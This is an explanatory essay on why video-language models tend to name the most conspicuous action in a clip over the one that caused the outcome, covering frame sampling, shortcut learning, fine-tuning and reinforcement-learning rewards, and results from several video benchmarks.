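# Why video-language models pick the conspicuous action over the one that caused the outcome

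## What the shortcut is and why training can favour it

A video-language model takes video frames and text, usually a question, and answers in text. Suppose one receives a twelve-second clip of a storeroom. A person in the centre jumps and waves both arms for ten seconds. Someone else at the left edge nudges a tall shelf with an elbow while squeezing past, and the shelf falls a few seconds later. The floor is concrete, so the jumping doesn't affect the shelf. A user asks why the shelf fell, and the model answers that a person was jumping.

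The model may give that answer because the frames it received don't show the nudge. It may also give it when the nudge is clearly visible, by applying a rule that worked during training, where the biggest movement in the picture was usually the right answer. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the training data without the reasoning the task's designers wanted, and fails when the data change.

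### What reaches the model

Qwen3-VL, a family of open models with 2 to 235 billion parameters, has a typical design, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A vision encoder turns patches of each frame into numerical features. A small network then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, a vector like those the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model processes these tokens and the question in one sequence and writes its answer token by token. A plain-text timestamp before each group of frames gives the model some record of when things happened.

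Models miss whatever happens between the sampled frames, and sampling rates vary a good deal. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, used two frames per second for Qwen3-VL, 32 frames per video for InternVL3.5-8B, and one frame per second for GPT-5 on videos under 50 seconds. MOSS-VL was trained on 1 to 16 frames per second depending on motion, but the released version defaults to one frame per second (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*, 2026). *The Escalator Problem* (2025) calculates that a fixed budget of 64 frames gives a five-minute video about one frame every five seconds.

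If the nudge lasts 0.4 seconds, a model that samples one frame per second has a 40% chance of receiving a frame from it. At one frame every five seconds, the chance is 8%. The ten seconds of waving fill ten frames at the first rate and two at the second. Sparse sampling therefore removes short events first, and lasting longer is part of what makes an action stand out.

Even a frame from the right instant may not show enough, since a still of an elbow beside a shelf does not show a push. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had reviewers check whether the sampled frames contained visible evidence of 609 brief, decisive events. At one frame per second, the reviewers found it for 41.7% to 44.3% of events, depending on the model, and at eight frames per second for 90.0% to 97.4%. Yet four open-weight models correctly answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of the questions whose frames contained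 enough evidence at the higher rate. The questions cover what happened, how often and with what result, so they test perception in general rather than the choice between a salient action and a cause. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) reports a larger gain from better frames on a simpler task. When researchers supplied three frames around every event in videos of a bouncing ball, a Gemini model's exact-match score rose from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%. This gain is an upper bound, because choosing those frames required knowing beforehand where the events were.

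### Salience and cause

A salient action stands out in the video through large motion, size, central placement or duration, whatever its role in the outcome. These features are all in the pixels, and one could measure most of them without knowing how the clip ends. Whether an action caused the outcome depends on what would have happened without it, which no clip shows. Under the usual test, familiar from tort law, an event is causally responsible if the outcome would not have happened without it, other things equal. The shelf would still have fallen without the jumping but would have stayed up without the nudge, so the nudge is the causally responsible event.

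In simulated video, such as the CLEVRER dataset's clips of colliding objects, researchers can delete an object and run the scene again. With filmed clips, an annotator has to imagine what would have happened without the object.

The but-for test counts too many things as causes, including gravity and the carpenter who never fixed the shelf to the wall. Questions about video mostly avoid this problem by limiting the choice to events in the clip. A harder problem arises when either of two causes would have been enough alone. If two people hit the shelf at the same instant, each hard enough to topple it, the shelf would still fall without either one of them, so the test counts neither as a cause. Lawyers address this by asking whether an event is a necessary part of some set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome, which is true of both blows. For a test set, it is simpler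 to leave such clips out or accept either answer, so that a model doesn't lose marks because of a problem in the definition.

The salient action is often the cause, as when the jumper lands on the shelf. A test item like this is a matched item, and one in which the salient action is not the cause is a conflict item. Only conflict items can distinguish a model that follows salience from one that follows causes. *From Cause to Effect* (2026) makes a related distinction between captioning, which aims to describe all salient events, and building a chain of events, which must include only the causally relevant ones. Training on captioning rightly rewards a model for mentioning the jumper, but it gives the model no practice in leaving the jumper out of an explanation.

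Other shortcuts cause similar-looking errors but rely on different cues. One is the background. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) reports that InternVL3-78B chose the action that suited the background in 48% of clips showing a person against a mismatched scene. Objects can also mislead a model. *TROVE* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues) describes how VideoCLIP-XL systematically mislabels people swinging on something as "climbing tree" when trees are in view. A model can also answer from the question's wording alone. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on blank videos collapsed for every model except GPT-5-nano, because models gave the usual answer about a procedure when they should have abstained. In the storeroom, by contrast, the background, objects and question can all stay the same,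 and the error is choosing the wrong one of two visible actions.

Position cues are closer to salience. A model might learn that the person in the middle or the last event before the outcome is usually responsible, and apply this even when the person involved barely moves.

### Shortcut learning before video-language models

Researchers have long discussed the general pattern as dataset bias and as the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unwitting cues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together scattered cases, including image classifiers that recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches. In another case, a pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from familiar hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to identify the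 hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

Their own toy experiment involved a shortcut close to the position cue. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star at the top right or bottom left of the image and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape. The network was meant to classify by shape, but a rule based on location fitted the training images equally well, and nothing in those images indicated which rule was intended.

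Researchers also found this problem early in question answering. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) traces it back to work by Goyal and colleagues, which showed that early models for answering questions about images relied more on the text than on the image. The paper notes that relatively few studies have examined the problem in video.

### A worked example

Unlike the shortcut in the stars and moons example, the causal shortcut is not perfect on the training data, but training can still favour it. Suppose there are 1,000 training clips, each with two candidate actions, and the more salient action is the cause in 900 of them. The rule "choose the larger motion" then scores 90%. A model that tries to work out the cause, and succeeds 85% of the time whether or not the more salient action is the cause, would get 50 fewer clips right, so training that rewards accuracy would favour the shortcut.

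A test with equal numbers of matched and conflict items reverses the order.

| Rule | Training clips (900 matched, 100 conflict) | Matched items | Conflict items | Half-and-half test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the larger motion | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Work out the cause | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If a share *p* of the training clips is matched, the salience rule scores *p*, while the cause reader scores 85% whatever *p* is. The two tie when *p* is 85%, and the shortcut scores higher only above that point. If the cause reader were 95% accurate, the break-even point would rise to 95%. Better perception of causes therefore makes training less likely to favour the shortcut, even if the data stay the same.

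With these numbers, a model cannot combine the two sources to do better than either alone if each gives only an answer, with no measure of confidence. The two disagree on 220 of the 1,000 clips: 135 matched clips that the cause reader gets wrong and 85 conflict clips that it gets right. Choosing the larger motion on those clips is correct 61% of the time, so the best combination on the training data is the shortcut itself. If the cause reader also gave a confidence score, the model could do better by following it on the clear cases.

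Training does not always select the higher-scoring rule, although the calculation also assumes that it does. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They trained networks on synthetic data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right less often but had a stronger signal. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, the networks relied more on it than on the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear ones. In a version with images, a coloured circle and a coloured square represented the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, tended to rely on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably.

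Waving arms cover more pixels than an elbow, and more frames, so a training set with 80% matched clips, which is below the break-even point, might still produce the shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also found that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the true label rises, which makes the two factors hard to separate in practice. But Hermann and colleagues worked with small classifiers, and we can't tell from their results how far below 85% the danger extends for a large video-language model.

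### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers adapt a pretrained model to tasks like this mainly by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a clip, a question and a target answer, and adjusts its weights to make the target more probable. The loss is the sum, over the tokens of the target, of −log *p*(token | clip, question, earlier tokens). If the target only names an event, the loss doesn't depend on whether the model chose that event by comparing motion or by tracing the fall back to a touch. The shortcut already gives the right answer on the 900 matched clips, so only the other 100 train the model against it. If the target includes written reasoning, the loss also covers the wording of that reasoning, but not whether the model used the frames to produce it.

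Reinforcement learning does without a target text. The model writes several answers of its own and a reward scores them; an outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. It samples a group of *G* answers to one question, gives each a reward *r*, and computes an advantage for answer *i*:

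A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model answers the question about the shelf eight times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Seven answers name the jumping and one correctly names the nudge. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. A single right answer on a conflict item therefore pushes the model strongly towards naming the cause.

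If all eight answers name the jumping, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the clip. A model that names the nudge 5% of the time will miss it in all eight attempts about two times in three, so the more a model relies on the shortcut, the less often conflict items can correct it. On matched items, the shortcut gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

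*What Broke & Why* (2026) objects that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages in lopsided groups relative to evenly split ones. This is true of a lone right answer among eight, which gets an advantage of 2.65, while each answer in a four–four split gets an advantage of magnitude 1. But the average magnitude over all eight answers is still smaller in the lopsided group, at 0.66 against 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops both the division and a correction for answer length. The lone right answer would then get 0.875, against 0.5 for a right answer in an even split, so a rare success on a conflict item would count for relatively less than it does with the division.

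The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on tasks such as mathematics and visual puzzles, using an algorithm called SAPO instead of GRPO. The team discarded multimodal questions on which all 16 sampled answers were wrong, and also those that a model got right more than 90% of the time. A filter like this would remove the storeroom conflict items on which the shortcut always fails, along with the matched items on which it always succeeds.

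The GRPO objective also subtracts a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training and a fixed reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. According to *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the penalty is meant to limit how much the trained model can deviate from the reference. Some later work, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits it. If the reference model usually names the nudge, the penalty slows a drift towards the larger motion, but if supervised fine-tuning has already taught the reference model the shortcut, the penalty makes the shortcut harder to unlearn.

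## What models choose when an irrelevant action is in plain view

The most direct test of the salience shortcut would be to make the irrelevant action in a single clip larger or smaller, leave the cause unchanged, and check whether the model's answer to a why-question changes. No published video question-answering study appears to have done this, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from tests whose wrong options describe something that is in the picture, and some from tests that remove or reorder frames.

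The closest designs come from video generation, where researchers have changed a misleading cue and left the relevant motion alone. In *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a coloured blob travels in one of eight directions across eight frames, and a model has to produce the sound that goes with that direction. The blob starts at a random point, so its position in a single frame doesn't reveal the direction. But colour matched direction perfectly throughout training, so a model could get the sound right from colour alone. When the researchers recoloured the blobs, a model trained directly on the clips fell from 100% to 52% accuracy on direction. Chance was 12.5%, so the model had learned something about motion, although it often relied on colour instead. A model also trained to give consistent output across recoloured copies stayed at 100%.

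*A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a mass on a spring. The researchers changed the colour of the mass but not its observed motion, then measured whether the generated continuation followed the colour or the motion. Independently trained models differed in how often they followed the motion.

Both experiments show that a network can learn to rely on an easy visual cue when the correct one requires comparing frames. But colour is a property of the moving object itself, while the person jumping in the storeroom and the person nudging the shelf are two separate possible causes. The models in these experiments also generate sound or video rather than answer questions.

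### Copying a visible person's action

*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish what they should do next from what other people are already doing. Each item shows a still photograph of several people. The prompt tells the model to imagine standing where the camera is and to choose the most appropriate action it could take next without moving elsewhere or waiting for a turn.

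In one item, the camera is behind home plate at a baseball game. The right answer is to lean forward and judge the pitch, as the umpire would. Two wrong options describe what visible people are doing: the batter is holding the bat ready, and the catcher is crouching with his glove set. A third describes a fielder watching from deep in the grass, which fits the game but not the camera's position. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from 2026, chose the batter's action.

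A bystander might sensibly join in with what others are doing, so copying someone else is not always a mistake. The researchers therefore used only actions that one person can perform at a time. For example, if someone is already batting, the person behind the plate can't bat as well.

The photographs come from COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday images. After automatic filtering for suitable scenes, two people checked each image and each proposed answer. The final set has 1,000 items from 440 photographs. In 618 of the items, there are three options, and both wrong ones describe the actions of visible people. The other 382 items add an option that nobody could carry out from the camera's position.

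The table gives the results in per cent. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the share of a model's errors on four-option items in which it chose a visible person's action. Two of the three wrong options describe such an action, so a model choosing among them at random would pick one 67% of the time.

| Model | All items | Right answer is active | Right answer is passive | Chose a visible person's action (four options) | Share of errors on visible actions |
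|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium (2026) | 66.1 | 50.9 | 94.3 | 21.5 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4, low (2026) | 58.3 | 40.9 | 90.6 | 32.7 | 77 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | 51.7 | 34.0 | 84.6 | 35.3 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low (2025) | 39.2 | 27.8 | 60.3 | 58.9 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 29.0 | 20.0 | 45.7 | 69.4 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 28.6 | 21.8 | 41.1 | 63.4 | 87 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.7 | 12.9 | 52.3 | 73.0 | 91 |
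| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 24.1 | 20.5 | 30.9 | 74.6 | 96 |
| InternVL2.5-8B (2024) | 16.1 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 77.8 | 95 |
| Random choice | 30.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 50.0 | 67 |
| One person, 200 items | 94.5 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 3.9 | 33 |

Five models scored below chance, which is hard to explain unless something in the wrong options attracts them. In most rows, the errors also fall on visible people's actions far more often than random errors would. Jung and colleagues conclude that the attraction weakens as models become more capable but doesn't disappear. The last column doesn't quite match that conclusion, because the errors of Gemma 4 and of GPT-5.4 at its medium setting follow roughly the pattern expected by chance. Some attraction may remain even in these two cases, because 67% may be too high a baseline. The human annotator's few mistakes went mostly to the option that was impossible from the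 camera's position, so that option may be the more tempting one.

The gap between active and passive answers is large even for the best model. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that recognising a situation and choosing what to do in it are separate abilities, but part of the gap could have a simpler explanation. The prompt rules out any action that requires moving or waiting, so watching or listening is a safe choice in almost any scene. A model that generally favours such answers would do well on the passive items without working out its position in the scene.

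When the researchers added an instruction not to choose an action that another person was performing, all five open models improved. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 29.0% to 57.1% and Gemma 4 from 51.7% to 70.6%, while InternVL2.5-8B gained only 8.6 points. A model can benefit from this instruction only if it recognises that at least some of the options describe other people's actions. So the models had often identified who was doing what and still chosen the visible action, perhaps because they treated the task as picking the option that best matched the picture. That strategy works for many visual questions, but it would produce the wrong answer in the storeroom, where someone really is jumping.

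Fine-tuning lowered or raised scores depending on the training data. Training on 5,272 examples of ordinary first-person footage with questions lowered the scores of all five open models, from an average of 29.9% to 18.2%. Jung and colleagues suggest that models can find the answers in such footage by looking for a body in the frame, because it often shows the wearer's hands and the objects they handle. Training on separate items of the benchmark's own kind raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to 75.2% and cut its choices of visible people's actions from 69.4% to 14.9% of the four-option items. But its choices of actions that were impossible from the camera's position rose from 6.3% to 23.0%, so it had learned to avoid copying the people in view without fully learning to reason from the camera's position.

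None of this measures salience as large motion, size or central placement. Photographs contain no motion, and the researchers selected people whose bodies were clear enough to identify their actions but didn't vary how much those people stood out. COCO's annotations record where each person is and how much of the picture they fill, so one could check whether models copy the larger of two people more often. Jung and colleagues don't report that comparison.

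### What the random-action control rules out

Before building the benchmark, Jung and colleagues ran a pilot on EgoNormia, a set of questions about socially appropriate actions in first-person video. They used GPT-5.4 to pick out 543 items in which someone other than the camera wearer was doing something. Each item had five options, and they replaced the last, "none of the above", with either an action from another video chosen at random or an action visible in the same scene.

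| Fifth option | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o chose it | Gemini 3 Flash accuracy | Gemini 3 Flash chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 56.7% | 11.0% | 66.9% | 2.6% |
| Action from another video | 57.5% | 10.1% | 62.6% | 9.8% |
| Action seen in this scene | 42.4% | 35.0% | 32.4% | 51.6% |

The random action in the middle row is concrete and differs from the other four options, yet the models chose it only about 10% of the time. Those two features therefore explain little of why models choose the irrelevant action from the scene. For Gemini 3 Flash, replacing "none of the above" with a random action adds about 7 points, and using an action from the scene instead adds another 42.

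Gemini chose the visible action 41.8 percentage points more often than the random action, while its accuracy fell by 30.2 points. On balance, about seven in ten of those extra choices replaced the right answer, and the rest replaced other wrong answers. For GPT-4o, about six in ten replaced the right answer.

The control doesn't show why models choose the visible action. An action from another video may mention tools or places that don't appear in the scene, so a model could reject it without identifying what anyone is doing. In one pilot item, the visible action is grinding a joint near the top of a handrail support, and a random alternative about chopping vegetables would clearly not fit the scene. A stricter control would use an action that suits the scene but that nobody in it is performing. If models chose that option as often as the visible one, the fit between the words and the setting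 would explain their choices. Some of the choices may also be defensible, because the pilot didn't apply the later rule that only one person can perform the action. In the handrail item, for example, a passer-by could perhaps help with the grinding.

### Choosing what to do and explaining what happened

In both the *EgoGapBench* error and the storeroom error, the model picks a plainly visible action that is wrong for the question, but the action is wrong for different reasons. In the baseball scene, the batter's action belongs to the wrong person, and a model can fail simply because it doesn't work out whose point of view the question refers to. "Why did the shelf fall?" leaves no doubt about viewpoint. The jumping and the nudge both happened as the answers describe them, and the model has to judge which one made the shelf fall.

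A model could therefore be good at one task and bad at the other, and some evidence suggests that success at one doesn't predict success at the other. *EMBER-Bench* (2026) tests memory for causes during long tasks in physical surroundings. At 151 points in these tasks, 16 models were asked which earlier event mattered and, separately, what the right action was at that moment. Both answers were right in 16.3% of the 2,416 pairs, only the cause in 32.3%, only the action in 17.5% and neither in 33.8%. Models therefore chose the right action 33.5% of the time when they had identified the cause and 34.1% of the time when they had not.

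The cause question names the action, so a model may have found the relevant clip by matching words to pictures without recalling a cause. *EMBER-Bench* acknowledges this limitation. Still, if naming a cause doesn't predict choosing an action even at the same moment in the same task, a score for choosing actions in photographs is a poor predictor of how often a model would name the jumper as the cause.

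### Causal questions with irrelevant details on screen

*CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the storeroom example. Its 1,015 videos average 13.7 seconds and show several people doing different things, and its 2,066 questions have six options each. One question asks why a child on a balance bike stops moving. The cause is an adult who crouches beside the child and does something to the child's shoe.

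The overall score measures more than the ability to name causes, because questions about reasons and mechanisms are only one of four types. The others cover what would have happened if something had been different, what will happen next, and inferences about people or surroundings, such as whether a cameraman is a professional.

Every question comes with a causal chain, a list of the events that support the answer, with times and boxes around the people or objects involved. To build the chains, the researchers began with videos in which annotators had already outlined and tracked each object. Gemini 2.5 Pro described what each tracked person or thing did, using clips cropped around it so that nearby people and things wouldn't confuse the description. Seven professional annotators checked these descriptions against the video and corrected them, producing 10,728 in all. A model then generated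 the questions, answers and chains from the descriptions and the video. On average, a chain has 2.36 pieces of evidence, which last 5.65 seconds and cover 8.3% of the frame.

The researchers then filtered the questions in three rounds. They dropped questions that a language model could answer without the video. They also blacked out all the evidence and the person each question was about, and dropped questions that a model could still answer. Human reviewers checked the rest, and only 40% of the original questions remained.

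Blacking out the evidence shows that a model needs something in those regions to answer, but it doesn't show that the event caused the outcome. With the shelf and everyone near it blacked out, no model could identify why the shelf fell, even if the chain attributed the fall to the wrong person. The causal claim depends on the model that wrote the chain and the people who reviewed it.

The wrong options come from two main sources. For the text-based distractor, a language model writes a plausible-sounding answer from the question alone. The video-based distractor is meant to describe something that is in the video but causally irrelevant. The benchmark then adds a near-miss version of the right answer and of each distractor, changing one detail but keeping the sentence structure. In the storeroom example, a text-based distractor might be that someone overloaded the shelf, a video-based one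 that a person was jumping, and a near-miss that someone nudged the shelf with a knee.

Human annotators answered 91.89% of the questions correctly. Three 2025 models scored far lower: Gemini 2.5 Pro at 50.34%, GPT-5 at 46.32%, and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, the best open model, at 45.30%. Random choice would give 16.67%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.14% without the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored 56.83% and 50.00% on questions about reasons and mechanisms, but only 34.54% and 32.62% when asked what would have happened if something had been different. The but-for test relies on this kind of judgement, so the models may often name a cause without being able to say what would have happened without it.

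Every model's most common wrong choices were text-based distractors, which merely sound right, followed by near-misses and then video-based distractors, which describe something irrelevant on screen. At first sight, this counts against the salience explanation. If models tended to choose whatever irrelevant thing was on screen, video-based distractors should be among their most common wrong choices.

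There are three reasons to be cautious about that order. First, the filtering removes questions on which the language prior, the answer that the wording alone suggests, is correct. This favours text-based distractors because the remaining questions are, in effect, ones on which the language prior is wrong. No comparable step selected questions on which the most conspicuous action was the wrong answer. Second, the instructions for writing video-based distractors allowed the model to invent a logical-sounding event that never happened, so some of these options describe nothing on screen. Third, an irrelevant detail can be visible without being salient. A person sitting quietly in the background is irrelevant and visible, but few people would expect a model to blame that person for a falling shelf. Zhang and colleagues didn't rank the distractors by motion, size or duration.

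These errors can mix in a single case. One video shows customers approaching the checkouts in a shop, and the question is how they know where to line up. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they follow the blue and yellow arrows on the floor. The arrows are there, but they point to product sections, and the customers were joining a queue that had already formed. The model chose a conspicuous, irrelevant part of the scene. However, arrows on a shop floor often mark a queue, so a model might have given the same answer without seeing the video.

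InternVL-3.5 made a different kind of mistake. Asked what would have happened to a pedestrian who failed to look ahead, it answered that a descending barrier would have hit the person. The right answer was that the person would have walked into the path of a car. The model described the barrier coming down towards the pedestrian, but the barrier doesn't do this at the times the model gave. Someone who saw only the chosen option might conclude that the model picked the barrier because it was visible, but the model had made up the movement that would have made the barrier relevant.

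### Right answers with the wrong evidence

*CaST-Bench* also measures grounding, or whether a model can tie its answer to the right times and places. Models have to list their evidence, with start and end times and a box for each second. The score for one person or object is the product of two ratios. The first is the time shared by the model's interval and the correct interval, divided by the total time they cover together. The second is the same ratio for the areas of the boxes, averaged over the seconds in which both boxes exist.

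Suppose the correct interval runs from second 4 to second 6 and the model gives 5 to 7. The two intervals share one of the three seconds they cover, so the overlap in time is 0.33. If the boxes overlap by half, the product is about 0.17. The final score averages these products over every person and object in the correct chain, counting zero for any the model omits. If the chain also includes the shelf and the model omits it, the score drops to about 0.08.

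GPT-5 had the highest average at 4.31%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.46%. Their scores for overlap in time alone were much higher, at 26.61% and 21.53%, so much of the loss comes from the boxes. Zhang and colleagues call an answer faithful if it is right and the grounding score is at least 0.1, and spurious if it is right but none of the model's evidence reaches 0.1. GPT-5 gave faithful answers to 12.68% of the questions and spurious ones to 32.91%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 7.60% and 42.26%. Only about 27% of GPT-5's right answers and 15% of Gemini's were faithful.

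The remaining right answers could have come from shortcuts, or from models that used the right part of the video but could not report where it was. Zhang and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves. Models have to write out coordinates for small regions, second by second, and one model, InternVL2.5-8B, often copied the placeholders from the prompt instead of filling in numbers. The test can catch a model that cites the jumper as evidence for the fall, but most low scores could equally come from a badly placed box around the person at the shelf.

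Giving the models the correct chains helped far more than asking them to write their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.98% when it answered directly, 50.34% when it first wrote a chain, and 75.61% with the correct chain. GPT-5 went from 43.90% to 46.32% and then to 71.88%. The researchers had removed any statements that gave away the answer, but a correct chain still describes events that the model may have missed and leaves out all the irrelevant ones. In the storeroom example, a chain would include the nudge but not the jumping. The gain of about 25 points over self-written chains could therefore come from better perception, fewer wrong candidates to choose from, or both.

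### Relying on the end of the clip

A video model could also rely on an event's position in the video, giving extra weight to whatever happens last. Studies that remove or reorder frames are relevant, although most test something other than whether a model can identify the cause of an outcome.

*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows models clips of someone carrying out one step of a practical task, such as cooking or repairing something. The 3,014 clips come from 32 first-person videos. Each clip lasts at most ten seconds and stops just before the result of the step becomes visible. Models describe in their own words what the person is trying to do, why the step matters to the larger task and what will happen next. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with a human-written reference.

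For 640 of the steps, the researchers compared 16 frames in order with the same frames shuffled, the last frame alone, and the scene name alone. The table shows how many points higher or lower scores were with the ordered frames than with each alternative, with 95% confidence intervals for the shuffled and last-frame comparisons.

| Model | Against shuffled frames | Against the last frame alone | Against the scene name |
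|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo (2026) | −0.31 (−2.34 to 1.69) | −1.36 (−4.53 to 2.00) | +40.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | +0.56 (−1.28 to 2.46) | −7.41 (−9.45 to −5.28) | +33.52 |
| Molmo2-8B (2026) | +2.38 (0.75 to 4.05) | −2.70 (−4.95 to −0.13) | +34.73 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (2026) | +1.43 (−0.68 to 3.39) | −3.08 (−5.44 to −0.62) | +35.75 |

The models clearly used the images, since they did far worse when given the name of the scene instead. But only Molmo2-8B benefited measurably from seeing the frames in the right order, and three of the four models did better with the last frame alone than with the whole clip. Pan and colleagues conclude that current models rely disproportionately on the static state at the end of the clip.

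That reliance may be reasonable, because the end of these clips contains more of the information needed to answer. In a separate comparison of 508 steps, the researchers varied where the clip stopped. The four models averaged 48.10 at the normal stopping point and 44.33 when the clip stopped half a second earlier. Their average rose to 52.01 when the clip ran until the result was visible, and to 55.06 when it also included the start of the next step. As one would expect, seeing the result helped most with identifying what the person was trying to do, and seeing the next step helped most with predicting what would happen next.

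However, the models did better with only the last frame than with a clip ending at the same point, and more evidence at the end cannot explain that. The earlier frames must have made the models less accurate. They may have contained distracting details, or the models may have represented each picture less precisely when processing 16 of them. Adding 15 seconds of earlier footage also lowered the scores of three models by 3.60 to 6.36 points. But that test used 16 frames in every condition, so longer clips left fewer frames for the step itself, and the drop doesn't show that earlier events are harmful in themselves.

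Shuffling the frames helps separate the effect of what the last frame shows from the effect of its position. If the models gave extra weight to the final position, shuffling should have made them perform worse, because it usually puts a different frame there. It made little difference to three of the four models. This suggests that those three used the content of the late frame wherever it appeared, which is closer to following the evidence than a position cue. However, the clips are short and neighbouring frames can look much alike, so a modest preference for the final position could have gone unnoticed.

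*Causality Matters* (2025) examines how models process video, using a yes-or-no task in which reversing the video reverses the right answer. The researchers measured how much each frame contributed to the response and found that information about time gathered in the last frame. When they reversed the frames, the pattern of contributions also inverted, whether or not they reversed the labels marking each frame's position. They argue that if the model merely accumulated visual content, it would still have favoured the last frame, so it must be using the order of the frames.

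The "causality" in the title refers to causal attention, a rule under which each token can draw only on tokens that come before it, not to whether one event in the video caused another. The last frame's tokens can therefore contain information from all the earlier frames, so a large contribution from the last frame doesn't mean that the model ignored the others. The inversion may also be due to the content of the frames. If the greatest weight moved from the last position to the first, it may be because a particularly informative frame moved there.

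Relying on late frames could cause errors in explanations, even if it is justified in *EgoIntent*. A nearly complete step shows a good deal about what the person intends, but an outcome often comes after its cause has left the screen. In the storeroom, the nudge happens a few seconds before the shelf falls. The last frame may show the shelf on the floor and somebody in mid-jump, with the person at the left edge already gone. A model that depended mainly on this frame would blame the jumper even if it had no preference for large movements, because the jumper would be the only candidate in view. Long actions are more likely than short ones to appear in the last frame, so reliance on late frames could look like a preference for salient actions.

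### Position within the frame

There is less evidence on the effect of position within the frame. *EgoGapBench* and *CaST-Bench* don't report whether models do better when the right person or object is near the centre. *CaST-Bench* has the data to check this, because its chains include a box for every second of evidence. One could sort the questions by how far the cause is from the centre and compare accuracy, but the comparison would have to account for the fact that causes farther from the centre also tend to be smaller and harder to see.

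Jung and colleagues turned first-person photographs upside down, which moves the camera wearer's hands from the bottom of the picture to the top, and asked models what the wearer was doing. The answers stayed nearly the same. The researchers took this to show that models identify the wearer's action from visible hands without considering whether the viewpoint is possible. It also suggests that the models didn't need the hands to be in their usual place for this kind of question. But the test can't show whether models prefer the middle of the frame, because turning a picture upside down leaves whatever was in the centre where it was.

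Zhang and colleagues avoided films and television programmes when choosing their videos, reasoning that shot composition makes it easier to locate what matters. A director who wants viewers to understand why a shelf fell will usually point the camera at the elbow that knocked it. Nobody aims a fixed storeroom camera at the cause, so a rule of choosing the action at the centre of the frame could work on films and television but fail on storeroom footage.

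## Whether the training and test questions teach the shortcut

Neither supervised fine-tuning nor an outcome reward checks how a model reached its answer, so a model that can answer a training question without finding the cause gains nothing by finding it. This is the strongest argument that the data is at fault. A model that names the jumper may have learned what its training questions rewarded. In the storeroom example, the 900 matched clips rewarded the salience rule in this way. The remedy would then be to write better questions rather than change the model.

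Test questions don't train a model, but they can hide its reliance on the shortcut. If a benchmark has the same flaw as the training set, a model that relies on the shortcut scores as well as one that doesn't. Developers choose their data and methods by benchmark scores, so they may keep ones that teach the shortcut.

Several audits have found many flawed questions. In nearly all of these questions, the flaw is that a model can answer from the wording, captions or a few frames, not that the most conspicuous action is the right answer.

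### Questions that models answer with part of the video missing

*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) ran six tests on 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks. Each test used three open models and flagged a question only if all three answered it correctly.

| Test | What the models receive | Questions flagged | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | The question and options only | 2,751 | 11% |
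| Audio | A transcript of the soundtrack | 1,685 | 7% |
| Narrative | Captions written at fixed intervals | 6,703 | 27% |
| Centre frame | The middle frame | 5,882 | 24% |
| Shuffling | The frames in random order | 8,280 | 34% |
| Bag of frames | Separate frames, which an image–text model matches to the question | 4,309 | 18% |

Many questions failed more than one test. After human reviewers corrected the results, the audit had removed 54% of the questions (55% in a later version of the abstract), leaving 11,332. Lim and colleagues describe the removed questions as solvable without visual input or temporal context. Many were removed because they didn't need temporal context, since only 11% of the questions could be answered by all three models from the text alone.

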